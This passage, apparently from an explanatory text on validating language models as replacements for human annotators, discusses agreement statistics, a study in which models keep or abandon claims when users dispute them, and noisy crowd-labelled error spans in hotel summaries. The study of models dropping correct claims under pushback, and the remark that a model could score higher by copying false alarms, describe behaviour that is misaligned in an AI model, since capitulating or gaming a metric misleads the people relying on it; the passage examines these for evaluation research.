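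If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest having several non-experts do the same task, then testing whether the model's annotations are closer to the expert's than the non-experts' are. This could suit medical forms, which students often annotate. The test would still treat one expert's choices as correct, and weak non-experts would make the model look good by comparison.

To calculate alpha for graphs, the test by Omar and colleagues needs a distance function, such as 1 minus F1, that also works between graphs of different texts. Their proof that the test controls false passes assumes a finite set of possible answers. Graphs meet this condition if their nodes come from a fixed list of concepts, but not if the nodes are freely worded.

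With a distance function, alpha and the margin both divide by the same chance disagreement, which cancels out as long as the model's graphs don't change it much. The margin then allows the model's average distance from people to be up to 15 percent greater than the distance between two people. If people typically differ as much as A and B do, with an F1 of 0.55 and a distance of 0.45, the limit is a distance of 0.52. A model that averages an F1 of just over 0.48 with people could pass, given enough texts.

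Whether the data qualify for the test still depends on the distance function. The causal graphs of inflation news exceed the recommended minimum of 0.2 with the lenient distance and with edit distance, but not with the strict distance. An evaluator could choose a lenient distance to qualify, but would then miss most of the model's errors.

Either test would also need suitable data. The therapy sessions have only two clinicians each. The news collection has four annotators and 104 articles, about the minimum for the test by Omar and colleagues. The collection with eleven causal graphs for each of 1,500 texts is large enough for either test.

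### Items on which people agree

As in the MNLI data, a model can match human agreement overall and still contradict people where they are unanimous. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 language models respond when a user disputes an answer. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each response by whether it maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim.

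To check the judge, one expert labelled 320 of the responses, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues take the similar values as a sign that the four labels are hard for anyone to tell apart. But when both experts gave the same label, the judge matched it only 44.9 percent of the time.

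The two kappas also come from different samples. The experts agreed on 69 of their 100 shared responses, so the judge matched them on 31 of those 69. Even if it had also agreed with the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts differed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100, while the second expert matched the first on 69. On the responses that all three labelled, the judge therefore agreed with the first expert less often than the second expert did, although the published kappas are almost equal.

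The disagreement was mostly about degree. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2 percent of the time. Researchers could use this judge if they only need to know whether a model kept its claim, but they should not use it to count how often models soften a claim.

For structured outputs, the equivalent figure is the model's error rate on the parts that every annotator included.

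### Error spans in hotel summaries

Sometimes people agree so little that a model matching them would prove nothing. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked crowd workers to mark errors in short promotional texts that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. The workers labelled each marked span as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Two people annotated each of 496 texts, and the researchers compared the two sets of annotations, counting a match when the spans overlapped and the error types were the same.

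| Pair | F1, longer descriptions | F1, shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First and second human set | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o and first human set | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o and second human set | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 and first human set | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 and second human set | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reaches the human baseline. This holds for the longer descriptions, where agreement between people was only about 0.20 and both models scored lower, but not for the shorter ones, where GPT-4o agreed with the first set of annotators more than the second set did.

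This doesn't make GPT-4o a good annotator. It marked 298 errors in the texts with shorter descriptions, while the two human sets contained 144 and 161, and Schmidtová and colleagues found that it often gave nonsensical reasons. Marking more spans produces more matches by chance, and a few of these are enough to exceed human agreement of only 0.11.

The human annotations were poor too. Only 24 percent of the workers passed two checks that contained obvious errors, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. When specialists at the hotel-search company reviewed a sample of the marked spans, slightly more than half contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description.

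If half of the spans in a reference are false alarms, an annotator who marks every real error and nothing else gets an F1 of only 0.67. A model could score higher by learning to repeat the false alarms. Before running a replacement test on such data, the evaluator would need someone to check the marked spans against the hotel descriptions and remove the false alarms.
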